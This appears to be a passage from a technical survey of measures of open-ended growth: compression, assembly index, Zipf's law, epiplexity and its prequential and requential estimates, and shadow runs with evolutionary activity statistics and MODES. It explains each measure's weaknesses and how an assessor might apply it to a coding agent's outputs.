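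The index differs from entropy, as its proponents say. The two strings above both have an entropy of 1 bit per symbol, yet one has twice the index of the other. The index also differs from gzip's output. Masierak (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index*, proved that deciding whether an object can be built in a given number of steps is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, whereas gzip is fast on any file.

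But the proof matches the index to a classic problem in data compression, finding the smallest set of rules that generates a string by joining parts. Ordinary compressors already give good approximate solutions. Bieniawski compared eight of them with exact values. On two-symbol strings chosen to have the highest possible index for their length, the best compressor overestimated the index by 4% on average and the worst by about 20%. On similar four-symbol strings, two of the compressors matched it exactly. Siebert and colleagues also recommend compression algorithms for estimating the index of strings, because their exact calculator failed to finish within 100 seconds for half of the random 54-character strings built from four letters. For programs and other digital outputs, the critics are right in practice, because an assessor who wants the assembly index will end up running a compressor.

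Assembly theory's physical claims are still disputed. Moriarty (2026), in *What time is it in Assembly Space?*, objects that Cronin and Walker equate clock time with a multiple of the assembly index, even though the index has no units.

### Comparing different moments of a run

A middling compressed size is as ambiguous as a middling Kolmogorov complexity, and in a running system it may only mean that disorder is slowly spreading. Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019), in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, try to resolve this by comparing a system with its own past. They study cellular automata, the family of grid systems to which the Game of Life belongs. Their first comparison compresses two states of the same automaton separately and then together:

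μ = (C(earlier) + C(later)) / C(earlier and later joined),

where C is compressed size. If structures persist, the joined file is shorter than the two separate files combined, and μ is high. The highest scores went to rules that leave the pattern alone or merely shift it sideways. Requiring the compressed size to grow over time removed these trivial winners and left rules with complex but still structured behaviour.

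Their second comparison uses a small neural network in place of the compressor. The network learns to predict each cell from its neighbours at one moment, and the score is its prediction loss at that moment divided by its loss on a later state. A low score means what the network learned no longer applies well to the later state. Cisneros and colleagues labelled 500 random rules by eye and judged 46 interesting. With the best settings, the ten highest-scoring rules were all interesting, and the top hundred included 41 of the 46.

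As a yes-or-no classifier, the network was right on 95.3% of the 150 test rules, compared with 91.3% for compressed size and 90% for calling every rule uninteresting. Compressed size therefore got only two more rules right than calling them all uninteresting, and the network got eight more. The team chose this ratio because it scored best on their datasets, so the result may overstate how well it works. The ratio alone also doesn't exclude noise. If every cell is set at random, independently at each of the two times, the two losses are about equal and the score is close to 1, as it is for a frozen pattern.

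Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, blur time instead of space. Their measure suits simulations made of many parts, such as moving particles. They divide a run into time windows and calculate how differently the particles move within each one. Small samples make even identical particles look different, so they pool the movements in a window, deal them out at random to imaginary particles, and subtract the differences that remain. This baseline is a close relative of the shuffled copy. The result is a series h with one value per window, and the score is a weighted average, over block lengths r, of

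‖h_r − h_r′‖² / (‖h_r‖² + η²).

Here h_r is the series averaged over blocks of length r, h_r′ is the same series averaged over the next longer block length, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squares. The constant η prevents a series close to zero from producing a large score. The score is zero if the differences between particles stay constant, however large they are.

In tests on artificial data, motionless particles scored exactly zero and uniform random motion scored about 0.00003. Two groups with different fixed velocities also scored low, and a cluster that split into moving groups scored highest. The measure largely missed a simultaneous change in all the particles' velocities.

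Akhtyrchenko and colleagues then tuned the rules of simulated worlds to raise the score. The tuned rules scored higher than random ones in 9 of 10 comparisons in one kind of world and 7 of 7 in another. This shows that a search can raise the score, but not that higher-scoring worlds are more worthwhile. The first set of comparisons also reused the starting states and random events from the search, so it is weak evidence about fresh runs. The team had planned to claim that tuned worlds are as ecologically rich as those found with neural-network measures of open-endedness, but dropped the claim because they found no way to measure it.

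### Zipf's law

Counting how often each component occurs is cheaper still. Zipf's law holds when the second most common component appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on:

p(i) = i^(−γ) / Z, with γ close to 1,

where p(i) is the share of the i-th most common component and Z makes the shares add up to one. Corominas-Murtra, Seoane and Solé (2016), in *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution*, observe that words, protein folds, LEGO bricks and the modules of evolved circuits all follow it approximately. They derive the law from a definition of open-ended evolution in which complexity grows without limit while each state carries over as much information as possible from the one before.

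Finding Zipf's law in a system's outputs doesn't show an assessor that the system is open-ended. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues acknowledge that the law can arise under different kinds of dynamics. Even random typing can produce it, for example if someone hits 26 letter keys and a space bar with equal probability, and each space ends a word. Every extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each particular word 27 times rarer. Frequency therefore falls with rank at an exponent of log 27 / log 26, or about 1.01. The curve falls in steps because words of the same length are equally likely, but its overall slope is almost exactly Zipf's.

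Shuffling the words of a real text doesn't change their frequencies, so the shuffled copy follows the law just as closely. Noise also satisfies the definition behind the derivation, because that definition uses Kolmogorov complexity. A string that gains one coin flip at every step grows in complexity without limit and keeps everything it had before.

### What a compressor misses

Compressors find repeated strings and uneven frequencies, but not regularities that can only be found by calculation. As far as anyone has observed, the decimal digits of pi have an entropy of about 3.32 bits each, while their Kolmogorov complexity per digit shrinks towards zero as more digits are included. The difference, their ideal high-order entropy, is therefore about 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten symbols. But a compressor also needs about 3.32 bits per digit, so the measured score is close to zero. Cisneros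 and colleagues found the same problem with the 256 simplest cellular automata. The disordered patterns compressed worst, even though eight bits are enough to specify any of the rules and each run started from a single live cell.

File compressors can miss even exact repetition. Gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32,768 bytes, so a second copy of a million random bytes takes up as much space as the first.

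The way an output is represented can reverse the result of a measurement. The string 010101… has the maximum high-order entropy if each digit is a character, but zero if each pair "01" is a character, because the string is then one symbol repeated. Grids pose a similar problem because most compressors read them as one long line. Cisneros and colleagues warn that this makes shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of a shape hard to match. An assessor can at least repeat the measurement with several reasonable representations and check whether the ranking of the outputs stays the same.

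None of these measures takes into account what an output does. Reversing one comparison sign in a working sorting program makes it put every list in the wrong order, but hardly changes its compressed size or assembly index. A coding agent could go from writing broken programs to writing working ones, or the reverse, with little change in any of these measures.

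## Training a model on the outputs to see how much it can learn

A neural network can learn a much wider range of patterns than a file compressor can find, so an assessor can train one on a system's outputs and measure how much it learns. Finzi and colleagues formalized this idea in January 2026 as a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

### The definition

Epiplexity applies to a random variable X whose values are strings of n bits. In practice X is a whole dataset, for example a thousand programs from the same stage of a run. A candidate model is a program P that can do two things within a time limit T: calculate the probability P(x) of any n-bit string x, and generate random strings with those probabilities. Among all such programs, let P* be the one that minimizes

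|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with the program's help. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest of them. The two parts of the minimum are the epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Epiplexity is the amount of structure in the best model that an observer with computing budget T can run, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable to that observer.

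Adding only a time limit to sophistication would have made every score close to zero, because a tiny interpreter with a timeout would then qualify as a model of every string. The requirement to calculate probabilities rules this interpreter out, since finding the probability of a single string would mean trying every possible input.

### Why noise scores near zero

Suppose X consists of n coin flips. A short program of c bits can give every string the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ, so the minimum total is at most n + c bits. No model can encode coin flips in fewer than n bits on average, so the time-bounded entropy is at least n bits. That leaves at most c bits of the total for epiplexity, however long the string is.

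The same subtraction bounds the epiplexity of a secure pseudorandom generator's output. For observers limited to polynomial time, the output has at least n − 2 − nε unpredictable bits, where ε is tiny. The total is again at most n bits plus a constant, so the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε.

Finzi and colleagues prove the entropy bound by showing that any good model of the generator's output could be used to break the generator. Such a model would have to give unusually high probabilities to many of the outputs. But probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more, and the chance that a truly random string is one of them is at most 2^−t. If the generator's outputs were among these strings much more often, anyone could use the model to tell the outputs from random strings, which a secure generator doesn't allow.

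Repetitive data also has low epiplexity. If X is 010101… or 101010… with equal probability, a short program describes both possibilities and only about one bit remains unpredictable. Noise and repetition therefore have similar epiplexity and can be distinguished only by their time-bounded entropy.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so practical methods search through neural networks instead. Measuring a network's length by counting the bits in its weights can greatly overstate what the network has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that a network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples must be highly compressible, yet methods that compress the weights directly can't shrink it very far. Both methods below instead encode the training process, from which anyone with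 the same starting network and training procedure can rebuild the weights.

The cheaper method is prequential coding:

1. Start with a randomly initialized network and a set of outputs from the same stage of the run.
2. Take the next batch and record the network's loss on it, in bits, before training on it. This is how many bits it would take to encode the batch using the network in its current state.
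3. Train the network on the batch, and repeat with fresh batches until the data run out.
4. Subtract the final network's loss on the same batches. The sum of the differences is the estimated length of the model:

   |P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

   where Zᵢ is the i-th batch, Pᵢ the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M the final network.
5. Repeat the procedure with networks of different sizes and different amounts of training. Training a network of N parameters on D tokens and then running it on V test tokens takes about 6ND + 2NV operations. Among the combinations that fit the budget, choose the one with the smallest total of model length and encoded test data.

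The model length in the chosen combination is the estimate of epiplexity, and the encoded length of the test data is the estimate of time-bounded entropy. On a graph of loss against training data, the sum in step 4 is the area under the curve and above the final loss.

The following example uses invented losses and assumes that step 5 has already selected the three networks. Each dataset has 50,000 characters from an alphabet of 64. The first five rows of figures give the average loss in bits per character over successive stretches of 10,000 characters.

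| | Varied working programs | Random characters | One line repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Stretch 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Stretch 3 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Stretch 4 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Stretch 5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Final loss | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Estimated epiplexity | 37,000 bits | 0 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Time-bounded entropy of 50,000 test characters | 150,000 bits | 300,000 bits | 0 bits |

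For the working programs, the losses exceed the final loss by 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0 bits per character. These add up to 3.7, which multiplied by 10,000 characters gives 37,000 bits. The random characters have the largest total loss but contribute nothing to epiplexity, because the network never gets better at predicting them.

Finzi and colleagues warn that the prequential estimate isn't a valid bound on the length of the model. It is the difference between two code lengths, each only an upper limit on the shortest possible code, so it can be too high or too low. The subtraction also relies on a theorem about observers with unlimited computing time, so a program of the estimated length might not run within the computing budget.

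### A more rigorous estimate

Requential coding avoids these problems by training on data that the network generates itself. It requires two networks. A teacher trains on the real outputs, and a student learns from the teacher as follows:

1. The student generates numbered candidates for its next training batch, using a pseudorandom generator with a known seed.
2. A selection rule compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities and accepts one candidate, in such a way that the accepted batch is effectively a random sample from the teacher.
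3. The code records the number of the accepted candidate, and nothing else.
4. The student trains on the accepted batch and generates new candidates.

Anyone who has the seed and the list of numbers can rebuild the student without the teacher or the real data. On average, recording a number takes slightly more bits than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)),

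where Q is the teacher's distribution and P the student's. The length of the model is therefore roughly the sum of the divergences over all training steps. Qiu and colleagues prove that the overhead at each step is at most 2 log₂(1 + KL) bits plus a constant below 5.21, which is negligible for large batches.

For example, suppose a character can only be "a" or "b". If the teacher gives "a" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Once the student also gives it 90%, the divergence is zero, although the character still has 0.47 bits of entropy. Requential coding thus counts what the student has yet to learn from the teacher and leaves out the unpredictability of the data.

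Transmitting a model this way could be extremely slow, because the encoder may have to draw around 2^KL candidates at each step. An assessor who only needs the length can sample each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. Finzi and colleagues report that this is typically 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding, depending on batch size, sequence length and software. Qiu and colleagues calculate that it takes about 2.33 times as many operations as ordinary training and twice the memory. If the assessor has saved copies of the teacher from throughout its training, the extra computation falls to about a third of that needed for ordinary training.

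The prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one. The two methods still ranked datasets in much the same order, especially within groups of similar datasets, though Finzi and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed. They recommend prequential coding for rough rankings, particularly when a loss curve already exists, and requential coding when accuracy matters.

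Neither method finds the best program. A requential code shows that a program of a certain length exists, but the best program might be shorter, or longer with a better fit to the data. Trying only a limited number of network sizes also adds error. Finzi and colleagues think such errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two datasets when the gap between them is large, which is a reason to ignore small gaps.

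### Tests with known answers

Elementary cellular automata are a good first test because their rules are short. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues gave networks a row of 64 cells, trained them to predict the row 48 steps later, and scored only the predicted row, so the results measure what a network has to learn about the rule's effects.

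| Rule | Behaviour | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | simple, periodic | low | low |
| 30 | random-looking | almost none | high |
| 54 | complex but partly predictable | high | medium |

All three rules are equally short, so the length of the generating program can't explain the differences. Unlike compressed size, epiplexity ranks rule 54 above the more disordered rule 30.

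The result for rule 30 depends on the number of steps. In another experiment, networks learned to predict its output over eight steps almost perfectly, on rows up to a certain size. Over 48 steps, the output was indistinguishable from noise for every network tested, even though a short program can calculate it exactly.

A second test used random sequences of eight symbols. Each sequence came with a table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another, and the experimenters varied how much of the table they hid. With the whole table visible, a network needs only to look up the probabilities, and with all of it hidden, it needs only to estimate them from the sequence. With part of it hidden, the network needs both skills, and the measured epiplexity was highest in these cases, as it should be. The networks learned a skill that the program generating the data didn't contain, since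 that program never had to estimate anything.

### Chess games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues used a chess experiment to test whether models trained on data with higher epiplexity also learn more useful skills. They wrote out games from the chess site Lichess in two ways, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position followed by the moves. In the first version, a network can work out the position by playing through the moves. In the second, it has to infer how the game might have reached that position, which is harder.

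Putting the position first raised both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy, although the games were the same. The gap disappeared at small computing budgets, where the networks probably learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

The team then took two networks of 10 million parameters, one trained on each version, and trained both further on 50,000 examples of each of two tasks. The networks were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the one trained on the version with the position first was clearly better at estimating which side had the advantage and by how much. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one game and one network size, and only one of the two tasks showed a benefit.

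The order also matters when an assessor compares stages of a run. If a coding agent's log lists each program before its test results in one month and after them in the next, this change alone could shift the score, so the format has to stay fixed.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. They used requential coding with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Epiplexity was also a tiny fraction of the total for text and chess.

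To reach larger scales, they used published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In the limit of unlimited computing, their prequential formula gives

S = (β / (1 − β)) · D₀^β · V^(1−β),

where V is the number of tokens in the dataset, and β and D₀ are constants that describe how quickly the loss falls as training data increase. With their constants for a trillion tokens of text, this works out at about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, which is around 3% of the total information. For images of 32 by 32 pixels it gives about 5 billion bits. These figures are probably too high, as prequential estimates usually are, but the ranking agrees with the smaller experiment. Converting images into tokens that represent larger visual features raised their epiplexity considerably, which is another sign that the representation matters.

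The ranking fits the common observation that training on text produces skills that transfer widely, while training on images usually doesn't. But text and images differ in many other ways, so the ranking can't establish that epiplexity is the reason.

A study of data selection comes closer to a direct test. Adaptive Data Optimization, a method from 2025, favours the sources on which a language model's loss is falling fastest. In experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 125 billion training tokens, it outperformed ordinary sampling on seven tasks. Finzi and colleagues found that the selected data also had higher prequential epiplexity. This is unsurprising, since choosing data on which the loss falls quickly tends to increase the area under the curve. The model's improvement on tasks that the method hadn't optimized for is more informative.

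### When the score misleads

More computing power usually reveals more structure, but it can also make epiplexity fall abruptly. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict rule 54 after 64 steps. Networks that predicted the final row directly seem to have learned how the moving shapes in the pattern travel and collide, and their epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget. A "looped" version, which wrote out every fourth row, did worse at small budgets. Beyond a certain budget it suddenly gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity dropped. The looped network had probably learned the brute-force solution of applying the rule over and over, which takes a lot of computing but very little code.

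Chess has a similar shortcut in principle. A short program that searches every possible continuation would play perfectly, but it would take impossibly long to run. AlphaZero instead uses networks with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops in score to be uncommon for natural data at realistic compute budgets. Even so, an assessor who switches to a stronger observer during a run should rescore some old outputs with it. If their scores also fall, the change of observer is a likely cause.

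A bigger problem for judging outputs is that the structure may be irrelevant to any task. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much a model learns, whatever the content. Suppose every program a coding agent writes contains the same useless block of 10,000 random characters. A network trained on the programs will memorize the block, and the fall in loss will count towards the prequential estimate. If the block were different in each program, it would count as entropy instead.

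One remedy is to count only the structure that helps with a chosen task. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) makes a theoretical proposal of this kind for market data. It would measure how much the data improve predictions of a particular target, such as future returns, and subtract the length of the model. For a coding agent, the target could be whether a program passes its tests. The score would be a better guide to usefulness, but only for that target, so the assessor would lose the main attraction of a measure that doesn't need a task.

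The mathematical guarantee that high epiplexity exists is also weak. Finzi and colleagues prove that there are random variables whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. For a billion bits of data, that guarantees only on the order of 30 bits, and the proof doesn't identify a specific example. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably invert. The much larger figures for text and chess come from experiments and don't depend on the theorem.

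### Tracking growth during a run

The epiplexity of all outputs so far would usually rise even if the system had stopped improving, so a rise in this total is not enough to show growth. With the constants for text, the formula above gives 64% more epiplexity for twice as much data of the same kind, because more data let an observer learn finer details. A larger computing budget also raises epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues estimate that when computing power is scarce, epiplexity grows as about T^0.19, or roughly 55% for a tenfold increase in the budget.

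Scoring equal-sized batches separately, with a fixed budget, avoids this growth, but a system that repeats the same rich set of programs in every batch would get the same high score each time. The assessor needs to measure the structure in a new batch that an observer couldn't have learned from the earlier ones.

The definition allows for this. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional epiplexity, in which the program receives some other information for free, and note that this information could be an existing model. A prequential version for an open-ended run could work as follows:

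1. Train an observer on the outputs up to a certain round, keeping some of them back.
2. Train a copy of it on the next batch, recording the loss before each update, and calculate the area above the final loss.
3. Train a second copy on an equal number of the older outputs that were kept back, and calculate the same area.
4. Subtract the second area from the first. The second area shows how much the observer still had to learn about the old kind of output.
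5. Add the new batch to the training data and repeat with the same batch size and budget.

Pure noise should score near zero because the observer's loss doesn't fall, and so should copies of earlier outputs, because the loss is low from the start. If a coding agent only renames variables or changes arbitrary constants, the observer can already predict the rest of the program and can't learn to predict the arbitrary choices, so its loss again falls little. Memorized test answers are harder to catch, because if they appear in the outputs, the observer may learn them, and the score would then count them as new structure.

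The observer should keep training on a mixture of old and new outputs. Otherwise it may forget old patterns, and they will score as new when they return. It also has to be strong enough to learn what the system produces. A score that settles at zero may mean that the system has stopped producing new structure, or that the observer can no longer learn it.

The amount of data limits this method in practice. One snapshot of the artificial-life world of Cicala and colleagues contains about 17 million bytes, which is enough to train a small network. Karpathy's *autoresearch* produces only about a hundred edits to one file per night, and a network trained from scratch on so little data would mostly learn the basics of Python. Starting with a language model already trained on Python would help, but its training data may also have included the technique the agent has just discovered, in which case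 the discovery would add almost nothing to the score.

Even a reliable positive score wouldn't show that the system had become more capable. When the first self-copiers spread in that artificial-life world, new structure appeared while the number of solved polynomials fell. A coding agent that switched to another programming language would also produce a burst of learnable structure, but it might not solve more tasks.

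Nobody appears to have published this measurement for successive batches of an open-ended run. Finzi and colleagues mention conditioning on a pretrained language model only as a possibility. The closest attempt is *Intelligence from learnable novelty*, a paper from July 2026 by Yanbo Zhang and Michael Levin, which uses a much cheaper substitute for conditional epiplexity. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, describe how it works. A fixed random network turns each input into a list of features, and a linear regression then predicts the system's outputs from these features. The score is

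½ Σ log₂(1 + η sⱼ²),

where the sⱼ are the singular values of the fitted regression, which measure its strength in independent directions, and η is a constant that sets the resolution. It takes a single calculation per batch and no network training, so a system can use it as a goal while it runs. But the regression starts afresh with every batch. A pattern that the system has produced since the first round can therefore earn as much as a new one.

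Vivekananda and colleagues also prove that this score can be the same for useful and useless features. In their example, each input consists of three independent random signs, and the task is to recover the first. A feature set that keeps the first and second signs gets the same score as one that keeps the second and third, even though the first sign can only be guessed from the second and third.

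Their experiments also suggest this. They trained image networks without labels on 1.28 million pictures, using different versions of the score, then tested how well a simple classifier could use the features. One version rewarded features that a fixed observer could predict. It reduced the prediction error on held-out images by 84%, compared with 19% for another version, but the classifier using its features was right on only 3.3% of images, compared with 7.0% for the other version. The cause of the gap isn't clear, because each version was run only twice and the versions differed in several ways.

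## Comparing the run with one in which selection is switched off

A stream of outputs can change, diversify and grow more complex even when nothing favours the better ones. Suppose 1,000 programs all start at the shortest length that still runs, and every edit adds or removes one line with equal probability. The programs can't shrink below the minimum, so their lengths can only spread upwards. After 10,000 edits each, they average about 80 lines above the minimum, and the longest is probably more than 300 lines above it. Some biologists attribute part of the growth of complexity in living things to this kind of "passive diffusion". Dorin and Korb (2010), in *Network Measures of Ecosystem Complexity*, doubt that it explains all of it.

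A control run repeats the real run with random choice in place of selection. It shows how much of the change in the real run is drift, so it serves as a baseline for a whole stream of outputs, as a shuffled copy does for a single output.

### Building a control run

An assessor can build one in four steps:

1. Find every point at which the system treats outputs differently because of their quality. For a coding agent, these are usually the choice of which earlier version to modify and the decision to keep the result.
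2. Replace each of these choices with a random one that has the same odds. If the real agent keeps 20% of its modifications, the control keeps each one with a probability of 20%.
3. Leave everything else alone: the starting state, the mutation rate or language model, the prompts, the population size, the number of modifications, the computing budget and the way of recording outputs.
4. Run several controls with different random seeds and compare the real run with their spread. A single control run may itself be a lucky one.

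Artificial-life researchers call the control a shadow run. In the usual version, whenever an organism is born or dies in the real population, a randomly chosen organism reproduces or dies in the shadow population, so both populations stay the same size and have the same rate of births and deaths.

Switching off selection is the hardest step. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues warn in *The MODES Toolbox* that in many systems it is difficult to isolate every selective event. In the artificial-life world of Cicala and colleagues, it would be easy to stop correct arithmetic from earning a program more interactions. But programs that copy themselves would still overwrite their neighbours, so selection for copying would continue, and the control would test only the effect of the arithmetic reward.

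A coding agent may also improve in a control run that keeps changes at random, because its language model has learned from a great deal of human code and tends to propose sensible changes. Such a control is still useful, but it measures what the model contributes without feedback rather than pure drift.

### Evolutionary activity statistics

In 1992 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a way to measure how much a population adapts. Most researchers now use a version based on the idea that a component is probably useful if it lasts much longer than chance would allow. A component is any unit the assessor decides to track, such as a gene, a whole genome or a species.

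Each component i has an activity counter aᵢ(t). It goes up by one at every time step at which the component is present, and components that have disappeared no longer count. If D(t) is the number of components present at time t, the main statistics are

A_cum(t) = Σ aᵢ(t),
Ā_cum(t) = A_cum(t) / D(t), and
A_new(t) = (1 / D(t)) Σ aᵢ(t), summed only over components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁.

The first measure is the total activity of the components present, and the second is the average per component. The third is new activity, which includes only components with counts in a window from a₀ to a₁, set using the shadow run. If almost no component in the shadow run lasts beyond 50 steps, for example, the window might run from 50 to 60, so that it contains only components that have just outlasted what chance would explain. In a population of 200 components, four with a count of 55 each would give a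 new activity of 4 × 55 / 200 = 1.1.

The assessor calculates the same statistics for the shadow and subtracts them. What remains determines the class of the system. Dolson and colleagues merged the classes that several researchers had proposed into one scheme:

| Class | Activity per component | New activity | Diversity | Type of dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero | zero | bounded | none |
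| 2 | unbounded | zero | bounded | uncreative |
| 3 | bounded | positive | bounded | bounded |
| 4a | bounded | positive | unbounded | unbounded |
| 4b | unbounded | positive | bounded | unbounded |
| 4c | unbounded | positive | unbounded | unbounded |

In 1997 Bedau, Packard and two colleagues applied the statistics to two artificial systems and to the fossil record. Activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems. The comparison was not quite like for like, because nobody can rerun the history of life without selection. For the fossils, the researchers instead had to assume that any species successful enough to leave a trace had probably been well adapted.

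The choice of component can determine a system's class before the run begins. The random bytes at the start of Cicala and colleagues' world include all 256 possible values. If each byte value is a component, no new component can appear, and the system can't rise above class 2 even if it evolves arithmetic. If each distinct 32-byte program is a component, almost every mutation creates a new one. An assessor should therefore choose the component before seeing the results and try at least one alternative.

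No finite run can prove that growth is unbounded, either. Dolson and colleagues say that most researchers seem to have judged this by looking at whether a curve was levelling off, and recommend instead fitting several mathematical models and checking whether the best one has a limit. Other researchers did this for a long-running experiment with *E. coli* bacteria and found that a power law with no upper limit best described the growth in fitness. This method is more careful than judging by eye, but it is still an extrapolation. A coding agent's results could fit an unbounded curve until the agent stops producing anything new.

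### Geb and the drifting shadow

In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that an artificial system called Geb had passed the test. Geb is a grid world in which agents controlled by evolving neural networks move, fight and reproduce, with no explicit score to maximize. Its activity statistics put it in the unbounded class. Channon also split that class into the three versions in the table, because total activity can grow through more components, more activity per component, or both.

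Channon later changed the shadow as well. A shadow that starts as a copy of the real population soon diverges from it, and after thousands of generations it may contain quite different genomes, with different chances of producing anything new. It then no longer shows what chance would do to the current real population. Channon therefore copied the real population into the shadow again at regular intervals, so that each comparison covers a short stretch from a shared starting point. Choosing the interval still requires judgment, because selection needs enough time to make a difference, but the shadow diverges again if the interval is too long.

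Even with resetting, the counters keep rising when a system stagnates. Suppose one component in a population of 100 is so useful that it never disappears. Its counter rises by one at every step, so the average rises by at least 0.01 per step forever as long as the other 99 hold steady. The shadow soon loses the component by chance, so subtracting the shadow's activity doesn't remove the rise. Channon therefore replaced the average with the median in 2003, and reported that Geb still passed. Dolson and colleagues consider this a great improvement but point out that the median also rises without limit if 51% of the components never change.

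Passing may not mean much. Carlo Maley showed in 1999, in work that Dolson and colleagues cite, that it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the top class without doing anything most people would call open-ended. Geb's result is good evidence that selection kept preserving new components, but it doesn't show whether later agents were more capable than earlier ones.

### The MODES toolbox

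Dolson and colleagues published MODES, short for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems, in 2018. Their software can use a shadow run, but in their experiments they used a filter that needs only the family tree of the real run:

1. Give every organism alive at time A its own label, which its descendants inherit.
2. Wait t generations, then keep only the genomes from time A that still have living descendants.
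3. Change each position in these genomes to a neutral placeholder and test whether fitness changes. Keep only the positions that make a difference, called informative sites.

If P(A) is the set of reduced genomes that remain, the four measures are:

- Change: the number of genomes in P(A) that were not in the previous set.
- Novelty: the number of genomes in P(A) that were not in any earlier set.
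- Complexity: the largest number of informative sites in any genome in P(A).
- Ecology: the Shannon entropy of the mix of genomes in P(A), which is high when many different genomes persist in similar numbers.

A component that never changes now adds nothing to change or novelty, which deals with the stagnation problem. The same procedure could work for a coding agent, with its earlier versions as the family tree and lines of code as the sites. Deleting a line and rerunning the tests would show whether the line matters. Renamed variables would still count as novelty unless the assessor standardized the names first. The third step also misses redundant lines, because deleting just one of two lines that do the same job changes nothing. Fragile code can therefore look more complex than robust code.

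The filter lets some drift through. In a well-mixed asexual population of N organisms without selection, an average of 2N generations pass before all living organisms descend from a single member of the original population. A filter much shorter than that will often pass several lineages that survived by luck. Selection shortens this time considerably, and Dolson and colleagues found that a filter of about N generations was usually enough in their experiments. They regard the remaining drift as mostly an advantage because drift can contribute to evolution, but it is a drawback for an assessor who wants to separate structure from noise.

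Their first test used NK landscapes, which are artificial problems that assign a fitness to every string of N bits. The effect of each bit depends on K others, so a higher K makes the landscape more rugged. The basic version had 20 bits, K = 3 and a population of 200. Change fell close to zero, novelty stopped, and complexity stayed at its maximum of 20 after reaching it, as expected in a system that has found a peak. With 100 bits, complexity rose to 100. Penalizing organisms for resembling each other kept several types alive, and this was the only version in which ecology exceeded 1. The penalty also lowered complexity, because it weakened selection for reaching the top of a peak.

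Dolson and colleagues found that higher mutation rates increased both change and novelty, and so did cutting the population to 20, where drift is strongest. They suggest that a small population holds fewer genomes at once and takes longer to explore, which leaves more to discover. That may be right, but they never switched selection off, so their experiment can't show how much of the increase came from drift.

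The second test used Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs, with 30 runs for each setting. In an empty environment, programs benefited only from copying themselves efficiently, and complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off. When programs could also get extra processing time by computing logical functions, complexity kept rising. Novelty slowly declined but closely matched change, which suggests that the populations rarely returned to old solutions.

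MODES can also be used with controls that remove one condition at a time. L. B. Soros used an early version in Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures, to test three proposed conditions for open-ended evolution, including a minimum standard that creatures must meet before they reproduce. Removing any of the three reduced change and novelty, which is strong evidence that Chromaria needs them all. Switching off selection entirely couldn't have shown which conditions mattered.

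### Organisms or ecosystems

Dorin and Korb object that activity statistics count new adaptive components without assessing complexity. They also think it is a mistake to look for growing complexity in individual organisms, since bacteria have been evolving for as long as humans have and most are still simple. They argue that the growth has been in the web of niches, meaning the ways species depend on each other and on their surroundings.

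They propose measuring this web as a network. With n niches there are n² possible directed links, counting links from a niche to itself. If e of them exist, the number of bits needed to describe the network is

log₂ [ (n² + 1)! / (e! (n² − e)!) ].

For five niches, this gives about 27 bits with 12 links, but only 4.7 bits with no links or with all 25. The measure therefore gives higher scores to webs that are neither empty nor fully connected. It also gives a random web the same score as an organized one with the same number of niches and links, which Dorin and Korb acknowledge is a serious defect. They suggest comparing the description of the whole web with descriptions of its parts, since large-scale organization should shorten the description of the whole. Their first implementation removes only one niche at a time, and the resulting score did not drop for a densely connected test network,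 as they had hoped it would.

Their objection is a good one for systems with many interacting agents, where the agents may stay simple while the division of labour becomes more intricate. But their own measure still needs a control, even though it looks at ecosystems instead of organisms, because a run with random selection would also produce a web, and the assessor would have to compare the two.

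### Training on random rewards

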